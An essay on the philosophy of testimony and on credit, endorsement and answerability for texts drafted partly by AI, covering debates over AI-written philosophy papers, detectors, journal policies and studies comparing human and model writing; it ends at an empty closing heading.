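# Credit and Responsibility for Texts Written by People and AI Together

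## What a reader relies on when taking an author's word

In philosophy, testimony means telling people something so that they may come to know it on the speaker's or writer's word. It includes statements in court, physics textbooks and a neighbour's remark that the bakery has closed. People learn most of what they know about history and science this way, as well as their own date of birth. Philosophers call this reliance on other people's knowledge epistemic dependence. Readers of a text usually rely on a named author, who gets the credit if the text is good and the criticism if it is wrong.

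Suppose a woman with an irregular heartbeat reads, in an article under a cardiologist's name, that her type is usually harmless. She cannot run the studies, probably could not follow their statistics, and would not know which to reject if two disagreed. She believes the claim because a named doctor wrote it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without possessing the evidence, including his own irregular heartbeat, the dangers of smoking, and the diagnosis of his stalling car. He thought the list was practically endless, but he did not think it made him irrational. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about why such beliefs are rational.

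### Evidence about the source, or trust by default

David Hume thought we learn from experience how reliable a person's word is, as we do with any other sign. The Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* quotes his claim that our confidence in testimony rests on "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Reports have mostly matched the facts so far, so we expect the next one to match. This view, called reductionism, holds that whatever authority testimony has reduces to perception, memory and inference, and that a hearer needs independent grounds for thinking the source reliable.

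Nobody has made the observations needed to show that people generally tell the truth. Someone would have to check a vast number of reports about medicine, history and biology without relying on other reports, and the philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that no one has the time or the means. Checking Alice's word against Bill's doesn't help without a reason to trust Bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists this objection among the standing ones to global reductionism, the view that a hearer must have reason to think testimony is generally reliable.

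In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) argues that the global project is hopeless and unnecessary. A hearer needs only a reason to trust this speaker about this statement on this occasion. That reason must establish that the speaker is sincere and competent on the point. Competence, as she defines it, means that if the speaker sincerely asserted the statement on that occasion, it would be true. It follows logically that whatever a sincere and competent speaker asserts is true. Her definition also rules out judging a speaker competent just because the hearer already knows the statement is true. A reader who already knows that the heartbeat is harmless can infer that the cardiologist got it right, but that reader isn't relying on the cardiologist's word.

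Fricker asks hearers to stay alert, often without noticing that they are doing it, for signs of lying or confusion. Without such signs, they may presume that a speaker is sincere and, on everyday matters such as what someone had for breakfast, competent. On subjects where people often go wrong, they may not presume competence and need to know something about the particular speaker's abilities. Cardiology must be one of those subjects, so the reader of the article needs the byline and the hospital affiliation. She also has less to go on than most of Fricker's hearers, because Fricker expects insincerity to show in a speaker's tone and manner, which a reader cannot hear or see in print.

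Experiments suggest that people are poor at detecting lies. If hearers must be good at monitoring speakers before they have any justification for believing them, then much of what we think we know from others is in doubt. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber have pressed this point against reductionists. Others, including Dan Sperber, interpret the psychology more favorably, and Tim Kenyon replies that hearers have plenty of context to use even when a stranger gives them directions. The dispute is unresolved. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, considers conceding that people can form reliable beliefs from testimony without monitoring anyone, and counts that as a major revision for a theorist who had relied on monitoring.

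For printed testimony, the objection is weaker than it looks, because a reader can assess a cardiologist by looking up their qualifications and publication record. The reader learns of these through more testimony, but Fricker's view allows this. It requires that the grounds for trusting a speaker not rest on that speaker's own word, and a medical register is someone else's word. Small children are a harder case for her view, because a three-year-old has no independent grounds for trusting her parents yet plainly learns from them. Fricker later made an exception for the very young.

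Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, began with the case of children. He thought that nature or God had equipped people to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, so taking someone's word needs no more defence than trusting one's eyes. Later anti-reductionists reached the same conclusion by different arguments. Coady argued that we could not even understand what speakers mean unless their reports mostly matched the facts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* classes as an a priori argument. Tyler Burge proposed in 1993 that a person has the right to accept whatever is presented as true and makes sense to them, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He took intelligible speech to be a sign of a rational source, so the hearer does not have to establish the speaker's track record first.

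Fricker calls the default right to believe what one is told a charter for the gullible. In her later example, Burge's principle allows a reader to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website if the reader has no particular reason for doubt. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook that reports, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader would have no evidence against the report, but it would still be silly to believe it. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that only hearers who stay alert for warning signs have the default right. Fricker had already considered this reply. She argued that a hearer who must constantly watch for signs of untrustworthiness is in effect assessing the speaker, so little remains of the right to skip the assessment.

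She seems right about that, so the two camps disagree less than their names suggest. Both allow the patient to believe the cardiologist. They disagree about an unsigned copy of the same article on a website the patient has never heard of. Burge's principle permits her to believe it, while Fricker's rules forbid it because the subject is a specialist one.

### What a person takes on by telling

People, unlike thermometers, can answer for what they tell us. The two views described so far leave this out. Reductionists want evidence of how reliable the cardiologist has been, and their opponents think we may trust the cardiologist without it.

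J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" to making a promise, and remarked that if he said it lightly, "I may be responsible for getting you into trouble". Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, defends that remark with what philosophers now call the assurance view. He separates telling a person something from merely asserting it in their presence. Someone who asserts displays a belief and lets the audience draw their own conclusions, while someone who tells invites the hearer's trust. That invitation offers the hearer a reason to believe that is not evidence, and the speaker intends the hearer to gain it just by recognising the intention to offer it. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, holds that an utterance becomes a reason for belief because the speaker openly assumes responsibility for its truth.

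Hinchman argues from cases where the exchange goes wrong. If someone tells you that it is noon and you refuse to take their word for it, they have grounds to feel slighted, unless you doubt only their watch. They have no such grounds if you merely overheard them telling somebody else. The teller has obligations too. If you take their word and someone then challenges the claim, you may go back to the teller and demand a reason, and if they give none, you may complain that they misled you.

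People will go to some trouble to avoid having to defend what they say. Hinchman imagines Stephen, who wants Anna to see that she was cruel to her mother during a visit to her parents, but knows that telling her so would start a row. On the way back, he muses aloud, as though to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. This gives Anna evidence of what he thinks but no right to make him defend it. Someone who says "Don't take my word for it; look it up" does this openly, still asserting the claim but no longer inviting the listener to rely on their word.

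Hinchman assumes in passing that a printed article can tell people something in this sense, when he lists a journal's readers among the people someone making an assertion may mean to tell. On that assumption, the patient can write to the cardiologist and ask how she knows.

The best-known objection is Lackey's eavesdropper case. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears unnoticed. You and Evelyn know the same things about the friend and are equally good judges of what people say. Only you received an assurance, yet it is hard to see why your belief would be better justified than hers. In *The presumption of assurance*, Faulkner (2021) raises the related worry that speakers sometimes lie or say things they have no authority to back up, so hearing an utterance as a guarantee does not by itself explain why anyone should believe it. Faulkner answers that the reason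 for belief comes from the trust hearers place in tellings.

A defender of assurance could also grant that Evelyn's belief is exactly as likely to be true as yours, but argue that you may go back to your friend and ask for reasons, while Evelyn cannot very well complain that anyone misled her. Hinchman meant the invitation to supply both a reason for belief and a claim against the speaker. This reply gives up the reason for belief but keeps the claim against the speaker, which is the part that matters for deciding who must answer for a text.

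Lackey gives the speaker's beliefs almost no role in what a listener learns. In her example, a creationist teacher named Stella follows the textbooks and tells her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. The children believe her, and they seem to come away knowing something she does not. Lackey concludes that we learn from one another's words, not from one another's beliefs. In a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, published under the same title, Zimmerman (2008) infers that a person's reliability as a speaker matters, whatever their reliability as a believer.

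Critics reply that the knowledge still came from somebody further up the chain who had it, and that Stella only passed it along. This reply does not seem to answer another of Lackey's cases. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later mentions it to a friend. The doctor's warning gave Persia good reason to distrust her eyes, so her belief is unjustified. The friend knows nothing of the drops and has good reason to trust her, and so learns that there was a badger, even though nobody better informed had told Persia about it.

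Lackey requires that the source be reliable and that the hearer have some positive reason to rely on it. If she is right, a reader can learn from a text even if its author never believed it. Whether that reader has anyone to complain to is a separate question, which the source's reliability doesn't settle.

### Depending on experts, and experts depending on each other

According to Hardwig, the patient has good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons to believe the claim. Her reasons are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good other evidence is. Hardwig insists that they are not evidence for the claim itself. Learning that the doctor has medical evidence for the claim does not make that evidence stronger, and a chain of such appeals must end with a person who did the inquiry.

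Hardwig thinks a patient who tries to be responsible by reading up on a medical question and judging for herself generally makes matters worse. Someone who did this for every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert judge them. She can reasonably ask whether the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such personal questions matter much more between layperson and expert than among experts, who can test each other's arguments directly.

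Philosophers disagree about how far to defer to an authority. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word replaces the reasons one already had. Lackey objects that a congregation would then be justified in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who announced that women are inferior to men. She would give an expert's word great weight but consider it together with everything else one knows. That looks like the safer rule for a patient whose symptoms do not fit the article.

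Scientists are no better placed than other readers to check work outside their own specialty. Hardwig's example is a 1983 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, with 99 authors, about the production of charmed particles, which exist so briefly that physicists can study them only by the traces they leave. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him how the work was done. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and around 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 collecting the data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that showed charm. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that gave the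 experiment much of its point, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

Hardwig turns this into a schema with five people. A knows that *m*. C knows that A knows *m*, and that *m* implies *o*. B knows that *n*. D knows that B knows *n*, that C knows *o*, and that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. E knows that D knows *p*. None of the five has all the evidence for *p*. One can say either that D and E know *p* vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or that only the community of five knows *p* and no member does. Hardwig leaves that choice to his readers, but he rejects the conclusion that nobody knows *p*, because then nobody would know most of modern science either.

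In a later paper, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig asked what such a chain depends on. A physicist who cannot check a colleague's figures has to count on the colleague's competence, honesty and care. So even in the most exacting sciences, what people know depends partly on the character of the people they work with. In *Believing on Trust* (2014), Kappel starts from these cases and proposes how such trust can ground knowledge. Hardwig had already observed in the 1985 paper that when a fraud comes to light, every researcher has to face how much of their own work rests on results they never verified.

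Relying on someone's word can go well or badly even if the person relying on it does nothing differently. Goldberg illustrates this with two versions of a case. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he uncharacteristically makes it up, and it happens to be true. Wilma listens with equal care both times, but she learns something only in the version where Fred knows. A reader's trust is calibrated when it matches the text's actual reliability, and no reader can achieve that alone.

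A reader relies largely on the source being competent on the subject and having some reason to be careful, such as a licence to lose or colleagues who will notice mistakes. Hardwig thought that experts who are biased or in bad faith do get found out by their peers, which is much of the reason a layperson can rely on them. People must also be able to question the source and get a reply, since the right that Hinchman describes is of little use otherwise. And when someone finds an error, the correction has to reach those who relied on it. A cardiologist who gives a hospital address and writes in a journal that prints corrections meets these conditions well. The same sentence in an anonymous leaflet may be just as true, but the reader has no way to know whether it is and nobody to contact about an error.

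### Four questions about one text

When a cardiologist writes up her own study alone, readers can learn four things from her name. The first is origin, meaning who or what produced the words. The second is contribution, meaning what each party did towards the work, which is the usual basis for credit. The third is endorsement, meaning that a person puts the text forward as something they stand behind. The fourth is answerability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to respond to challenges, correct errors and bear the consequences. Readers seldom need to separate these, because the same person is so often behind all four.

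In a ghostwritten speech, the person who wrote the words, the people who deserve credit and the person who endorses the result are not all the same. Suppose a finance minister gives a speech on unemployment. A speechwriter wrote nearly every sentence, a statistician in the ministry supplied the figures, and the minister chose the theme and cut two jokes. Credit, if divided, would go to all three in unequal shares. But only the minister endorses the speech, by giving it, and if a figure proves wrong, the minister has to go back to parliament and correct the record. Saying that the speechwriter put the figure in would explain the mistake but not excuse it. The speechwriter may well have to answer for it too, but to the minister in private.

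Small changes to the story can change one element without changing the others. If the minister reads the draft and throws it away, the words have the same origin and the same contributors, but nobody has endorsed them, and a journalist who found the draft could not fairly report it as the minister's view. If the minister delivers the speech without believing it, much as Stella taught evolution, the minister has still endorsed it and still has to answer for it. If the minister dies the morning after delivering it, the speech still has an endorser, but somebody else at the ministry will have to correct the figure.

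How much it matters who wrote a text depends on what the reader is using it for. Few listeners feel cheated by a minister's ghostwritten speech, because they know ministers use speechwriters and they are not judging the minister's writing ability. They would mind a ghostwritten exam essay or letter of condolence, because its words are supposed to be evidence about the person who sends it.

The physics paper is a similar case. According to Bugg, the few people who had worked most closely on the data drafted its three and a half pages, the other authors revised the draft, and the team then met to argue over the analysis and the presentation. So a handful of people wrote most of the words, while 99 put their names to numbers that many of them could not have explained. An institution can even vouch for a claim that none of its members believes in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy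 discusses a 2002 report from the 47-member United Nations Population Commission, and imagines in it a combined claim about population trends in North, Central and South America. The researchers had divided the work by region without comparing results, so before the report came out no member believed the whole claim or had the evidence for it. The Commission still stood behind the claim, and a government that found a mistake would know to contact the Commission.

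A large language model, an AI system that produces text one word or word fragment at a time from patterns learned in training, makes both origin and contribution harder to judge. The effect on origin is plainest, because a reader can no longer infer from the name on a page that the named person, or any person, produced the sentences. Contribution is unclear because the model may have done anything from fixing the commas to supplying the argument, and the finished text seldom shows which. This is a problem for journals, whose formal criteria for authorship depend on who did what. As with the ghostwritten speech, endorsement and answerability stay with whoever puts the text forward, whether or not the output counts as testimony in its own right. But readers also used to treat a signature as a sign of thought. Someone who signed ten pages on heart rhythm had usually written them or paid a person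 who knew the subject to do it, and either way the work involved suggested that somebody had thought about the claims. People who sign machine-drafted pages have the same duty to answer for them, but their signatures are much weaker evidence that anyone has checked the claims.

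## Should philosophers read prose written by AI?

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre 2026) reports that the journal knew this and hoped to start a debate. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The journal lists him as the only author.

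AI help is already fairly common in philosophy. Noichl (2026) ran a detector over 11,954 papers from 2021 to 2026 and estimated, in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on the detector and on how many false alarms one accepts, a caution repeated in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026).

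### The thinking behind the words

TsviBT (2025) argued in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that nobody should share a language model's text as though a person had written it, and that readers are wise to skip it when somebody does. The argument starts from two people who arrive at identical texts by different trains of thought. TsviBT thinks this difference matters a great deal to readers, even though they see only the words, because they use a text to find out what its author thinks and how the author came to think it. Someone struggling to express a new idea may write a sentence that is literally false, and a patient reader can often still work out what they meant, but that effort is wasted if nobody meant anything by the text.

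TsviBT then argues that people who assert something in public stake some of their reputation on it. Others roughly keep track of who has been right about what, and may trust one friend on mathematics and another on dealing with emotions. They also expect to be able to ask the author for an example, which alternatives the author rejected, or what the author still doubts. This is close to Hinchman's point that a hearer may go back to the teller for reasons. According to TsviBT, no one stakes a reputation on a model's text or can answer such questions about it. No one is continuing the inquiry either, so no one will notice next month that the claim was wrong.

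Asking questions also lets people trace a claim to its source. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness. TsviBT complains that language models produce unsourced summaries of what people generally say, which prevent this tracing. The problem probably gets worse when many authors draft with the same model, since readers could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

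Nobody can hold the model to its words, but this argument overlooks the person who published them. Goldstein put his name to the article, other philosophers can write to him about it, and his standing will suffer if it is bad. TsviBT even insists that people who post a model's text and turn out to be wrong may not excuse themselves by calling it just AI slop. That seems right, but it implies that they did stake their reputations on the text. The complaint is then about people who publish things they are not prepared to defend, whether or not they wrote the prose themselves.

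Even if models turn out to have minds, TsviBT would still say that a text written by a model is not *your* testimony. The rest of the objection is that you may be unable to answer follow-up questions about the text. An author who merely approved a paragraph may not know why it uses "undermines" where "weakens" would have been fairer.

TsviBT thinks that an author who studied the draft properly would no longer want it. If the text contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second claim is the weak one, because many people know a subject well but write badly about it, or know it well in another language. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission,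 What Should You Do?* (2026), Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who edits journal submissions, describes such authors relying on AI to get the language or a discipline's conventions right. He adds that the tools aren't yet good enough for this.

Most serious use of AI falls between borrowing a single synonym and posting a generated essay unedited. TsviBT accepts this, writing, "The more you change it, the less my objection applies". One disputed case was a LessWrong post that Buck generated with Claude and then edited substantially. A commenter picked out a sentence in which Buck recalls spending a lot of time online as a teenager, which would be worthless if a model had made it up. The sentence appeared word for word in the draft Buck wrote before using Claude, which Buck had also posted. Another commenter said that nearly all the same objections apply to ghostwriters, but that nobody worried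 much about them because they are expensive.

How much it matters whether AI wrote a text depends on what the reader can check. The commenter who examined Buck's post imagined two other posts. One consists of a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unproved claim in arithmetic. If a reader can easily verify the number, it is just as valuable when a model produces it. The other post collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, and it loses all its value if a model wrote it. Philosophy papers fall between the two. A reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but usually has to trust the author that the paper represents Kant fairly or that it discusses the serious objections.

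### Authorship as a sign of quality

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, made a more modest case in July 2026. He does not want to receive AI-written emails about philosophy, and he thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he accepts some uses of language models. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his reasons at length. They concern higher-order evidence, the same kind of evidence the heart patient has when she trusts a cardiologist she cannot check.

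Schwitzgebel grants that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But philosophers have limited time and miss nuances even slightly outside their specialty, so they look for signs of what deserves attention. One sign is that an article appeared in *Ethics* or *Noûs*, since several experts must have judged it by demanding standards. Another is that an expert wrote it. Human experts, he says, "think differently and better than LLMs", and their choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not know they have. So a reader who learns that an expert composed a text has more reason to take it seriously than one who learns that a model did, even if the words are exactly the same. Similarly, if a meteorologist and a guesser issue the same weather forecast, it is sensible to trust the meteorologist's more until the weather arrives.

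One commenter described losing this kind of evidence after giving Claude their own half-written paper to finish. They sometimes got stuck on the reasoning in the result. They had always assumed that a hard passage by a human author would make sense in the end, but they had no such confidence with Claude's text and could not tell whether it was worth the effort.

Schwitzgebel thinks that even if an expert reads the model's draft and agrees with all of it, this assent is much weaker than composing. It is easy to let an approximate word stand once it is on the page. And if experts do not know everything that guides their own phrasing, they cannot check a draft for what is missing, so they will never find out that they would have put it slightly differently.

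There is some evidence that people accept AI-written text even when it sounds less like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of the 55 used it to generate much of their text. These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people writing without AI did, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among them. Heavy use may not have caused this difference, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people without strong views may have used it most.

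In the same paper, three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The models changed the meaning even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. A model fixing the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently. A philosopher would probably catch that, but might not catch every such change in a thirty-page paper. The researchers did not test philosophers and used only small models, so nobody knows how often an expert would approve a revision without noticing that it had changed the meaning.

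Daniel Kodsi, who edits the *Philosophers' Magazine*, thinks AI drafting is not essentially new, because writers have always relied on teachers, editors, style guides and stock phrases. Basbøll reports this defence in *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) and rejects it. In Basbøll's view, researchers publish mainly to expose their results to criticism from qualified peers, which makes them open to correction, so they must show how they reached those results.

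Kodsi's comparison fits an editor who queries a sentence and leaves the author to decide. It fits a full draft less well, because the author starts from many choices they did not make and has to notice which ones to undo. But what Basbøll asks for does not strictly require authors to write the sentences themselves. An author who can defend every step under questioning is corrigible, whoever drafted the paper. The risk is that an author can approve a draft without ever becoming able to defend it.

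### What journals could do about it

Even if Schwitzgebel is right about emails, his argument may not extend to journals. Dale Miller, another commenter on his argument, agreed that it is useful to know whether a person wrote an unpublished paper found online. But he thought publication in *Ethics* was such strong evidence that a paper is worth reading that authorship hardly matters after that. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that quality varies dramatically even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees. Miller conceded that he too would rather read someone he respects. But given two papers from the same journal, one by a stranger and one by an AI, he did not see why he should be much more inclined to read the stranger's.

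Miller seems to have the stronger argument when it comes to readers of published work. But an editor can't use the journal's approval as evidence when deciding whether to give it. Approval is also informative only as long as referees have time to read carefully. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that some philosophy journals already face floods of AI-generated submissions. An editor with two hundred papers and thirty willing referees can use anything that predicts which papers deserve a reading.

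Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel that an expert's choice of words is valuable but objects to making it a condition of publication. He argues that because nobody can publicly verify that a person wrote a paper, editors would have to rely on pledges and their own judgment. Authors would then get published because editors already trusted them, or because the authors knew what a particular group takes for human prose, and peer review would lose even the pretense of anonymity. Rules against plagiarism, by contrast, work because an accuser can produce the copied source. Another commenter, Jessie Ewesmont, replied that editors can give authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases and still reject the obvious ones, and that announcing the rule would deter some people from submitting.

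Detection has improved enough to weaken Alshanetsky's objection. Noichl describes the detectors of three years ago as extremely unreliable and the best current ones as pretty reliable. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* cites large audits in which Pangram, a commercial detector, rarely flagged ordinary human writing, including writing by non-native speakers of English. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has used Pangram to enforce a rule about AI use in its position-paper track. It announced that it would reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review and would request evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123 (NeurIPS 2026).

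AI detectors respond to wording, so they may flag a philosopher who has a good idea and lets a model phrase it, and may well miss one who takes the idea from a model and rewrites it by hand. Alshanetsky, in *Where does human thinking end and AI begin?*, worries that accountability suffers when nobody can tell whether a professional directed the work or just typed a few prompts. He proposes an "authorship protocol" to show the difference. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, suggests a similar "proof of interaction", in which, for instance, an editor verifies an AI-generated passage and signs off on it. Srivastava admits that people could fake the edits. Still, such a record at least concerns what somebody did with the text, which matters more to a reader than where its phrasing came from.

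### Do experts still think better than the models?

Schwitzgebel's argument depends on his premise that experts think better than LLMs. The most direct test of that premise is a small study from China, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Philosophy students and scholars rated anonymous answers to philosophical questions each year from 2023 to 2025. Eleven philosophers with doctorates wrote some of the answers and OpenAI's models wrote the rest. The scores are averages on a five-point scale.

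| Year | Model | AI answers | Philosophers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In the last year, the AI answers scored higher even on originality, by 3.8 to 3.6. In interviews, the same raters still insisted that AI lacked originality and real understanding. As they grew more familiar with AI, they drew a sharper boundary around genuinely philosophical thinking. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) quotes this finding from the published version. The raters may have been changing their standard to exclude AI, or they may have noticed something that their scoring scheme missed. Only 16 people took part at the start and 12 at the end, many of them students. An answer to a set question is also very different from a journal article, and a professor answering one for a survey may not have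 tried very hard. On the other hand, GPT-4.5 is no longer close to the best model available.

People have fared better in longer scholarly writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts compared literature reviews and ranked the human-written ones first. An AI judge reversed the order. For overall usefulness, it gave the human drafts a score of 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490 on the Elo scale used in chess. So we cannot settle the question by asking another model, at least without first calibrating it against human experts.

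Editors' experience also partly supports Schwitzgebel. In July 2026, Easwaran said that he had suspected AI in about a dozen papers and thought one of them promising enough to send to a referee. Daniel Greco had yet to see a good AI paper, though he, like Easwaran, would not reject one because an AI wrote it. He compares philosophy papers to mathematical proofs, which are valuable for the understanding they give readers, whoever wrote them. But editors can only count the AI papers they recognise, and they would miss a good one because it would look like any other good paper. Judging by Noichl's 12%, a fair amount of AI-assisted text probably gets past referees.

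The management journal *Organization Science* ran an AI detector over everything it received, which WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* puts at 6,957 submissions over five years. The journal's AI task force reports in *More Versus Better* (2026) that submissions have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT and that the quality of the writing has fallen. Editors were far more likely to reject a paper without review if more than 30% of its text was AI-generated. They invited only 3.2% of papers with 70% or more AI text to be revised and resubmitted, less than a third of the rate for papers with little AI text. Papers with 15% to 30% AI text did slightly better than average. *Using LLMs to help you write papers* quotes the task force's view that the editors probably did not recognise the writing as AI-generated, so prejudice against AI is an unlikely explanation for the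 rejections.

None of this proves that AI made any particular paper worse, since people with little to say may be the ones who have AI do most of their writing. But AI use can still help an editor judge a paper's quality, even if it didn't affect that quality. The same figures also show why people keep submitting these papers. *time for slow philosophy* points out that someone who can produce more than three times as many papers with AI probably improves their chances of publication even if each paper does worse.

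The premise therefore looks sound for the average submission in 2026 and doubtful for short answers. It could also become false fairly soon for the best AI work. The first *AI Philosophy Competition* has recruited David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Easwaran and Greco, among others, to judge essays that are mostly AI-generated. Only such essays may enter, so the results should show how good the best AI-generated essays are but not how they compare with human work.

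### Whether a language model can testify

TsviBT's title takes a side in a dispute among philosophers about whether machines can give testimony. Most theories of testimony rule it out, and Freiman's (2024) *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* traces this to the assumptions that a testifier must intend to tell people something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. Annette Baier held that machines can disappoint us but cannot betray our trust as people can. Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", although she allows that passengers learn the train times from them.

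Lackey's position is harder to understand. She holds that Stella's pupils learn from their teacher's words and not from her beliefs, and that a communication can be testimony just because hearers reasonably take it to convey information. These views would seem to allow a reliable machine to testify, but she restricts testimony to persons on the grounds that they, unlike other sources of belief, have intentions, desires and motives. It is not obvious why these should matter on an account that sets aside the speaker's beliefs.

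Freiman agrees that machines lack intentions and cannot be responsible for anything. But people form beliefs from sentences that machines produce, as when a car's navigation system announces that road 31 is closed, and this isn't much like reading a thermometer. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output must state a proposition or let the hearer infer one. An AI must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. Receiving it must also feel similar to receiving testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree. A virtual assistant that calculates and reports how many vaccine doses people have had meets the conditions. A defibrillator playing a recorded instruction doesn't, and neither does a phone reading out a text message from the hearer's brother, because that is the brother's testimony. For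 the hearer to gain knowledge, the proposition must also be true.

Freiman's category of AI-testimony suits a chatbot's answer to a private question. Its condition about how the output feels to the user is odd, since it makes the status of a claim depend partly on the design of the voice or screen. More importantly, the condition that no human be directly involved excludes most of the texts that philosophers are arguing about. Goldstein, for example, was directly involved in his article, since he chose its thesis, corrected it and sent it to a journal. An edited and signed text like his is not AI-testimony in Freiman's sense, and TsviBT denies that it is the author's own.

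Readers need not settle whether AI output is testimony, because a person who endorses the text can answer for it either way. If AI output is not testimony, someone who reads it unsigned is relying on an instrument and needs grounds for thinking the instrument reliable. When a person puts the text forward as their own claim, the reader can also question that person. If AI output is testimony, the reader still cannot make the model answer for it. Freiman traces responsibility to the people and institutions behind the technology but admits that, with so many involved, it is difficult to say who is responsible for what. A signature solves that problem for the reader by naming one of them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, lists several models that helped to draft and edit the paper and then accepts responsibility for all its claims and errors, so readers know whom to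 write to.

Knowing whom to write to about a sentence does not make it more likely to be true. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". This sentence has strong support if it comes from a calibrated test with logs and standards that would expose a mistake, but very little if a model produced it because similar numbers are common in such reports.

### Fluency and checking in numbers

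Two examples with invented figures show how much a reader loses when AI makes good prose cheap, and how much depends on checking.

Suppose that half of 100 authors have mastered their subject, and that 80% of the masters write fluent prose but only 20% of the others do. That makes 40 fluent masters and 10 fluent others, so a reader of a fluent page can be 80% confident that its author is a master. Now suppose that AI allows 70% of the others to produce fluent prose, while the masters write as before. There are then 40 fluent masters and 35 fluent others, so the probability falls to 40 out of 75, or about 53%, which is barely above the 50% the reader started with.

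Clumsy prose also becomes weaker evidence that its author is not a master. Before AI, 10 masters and 40 others wrote badly, so the chance that a clumsy page was by a master was 20%. With AI, the same 10 masters still write badly but only 15 of the others do, so the chance rises to 40%.

If the reader could be sure that the author had written the page without AI, the probability would go back to 80%, provided that masters and others were equally likely to work unaided. This part of Schwitzgebel's case would hold even if models thought as well as experts and wrote superbly, because the reader's difficulty is that anyone can now produce the same page.

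For the second example, suppose claims are right 99% of the time if somebody has checked them and 85% of the time if nobody has. With a 90% chance that somebody checked, a claim's reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.85, or 97.6%. If the chance of checking is only 30%, reliability drops to 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.85, or 89.2%. A thousand claims would contain 24 errors on average in the first case and 108 in the second.

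The second calculation assigns an unchecked sentence the same risk whether a person or a model wrote it. This is a simplification, because people who compose their own sentences often check things along the way. Human authorship is therefore some evidence of checking, but it is indirect and can mislead in either direction, since an author may verify every line of a machine's draft or write a paper from memory. Readers need evidence of checking as well as of authorship, because they can know that a philosopher wrote every word of a paper without knowing whether anybody looked up the quotations.

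## Why journals refuse to list AI as an author

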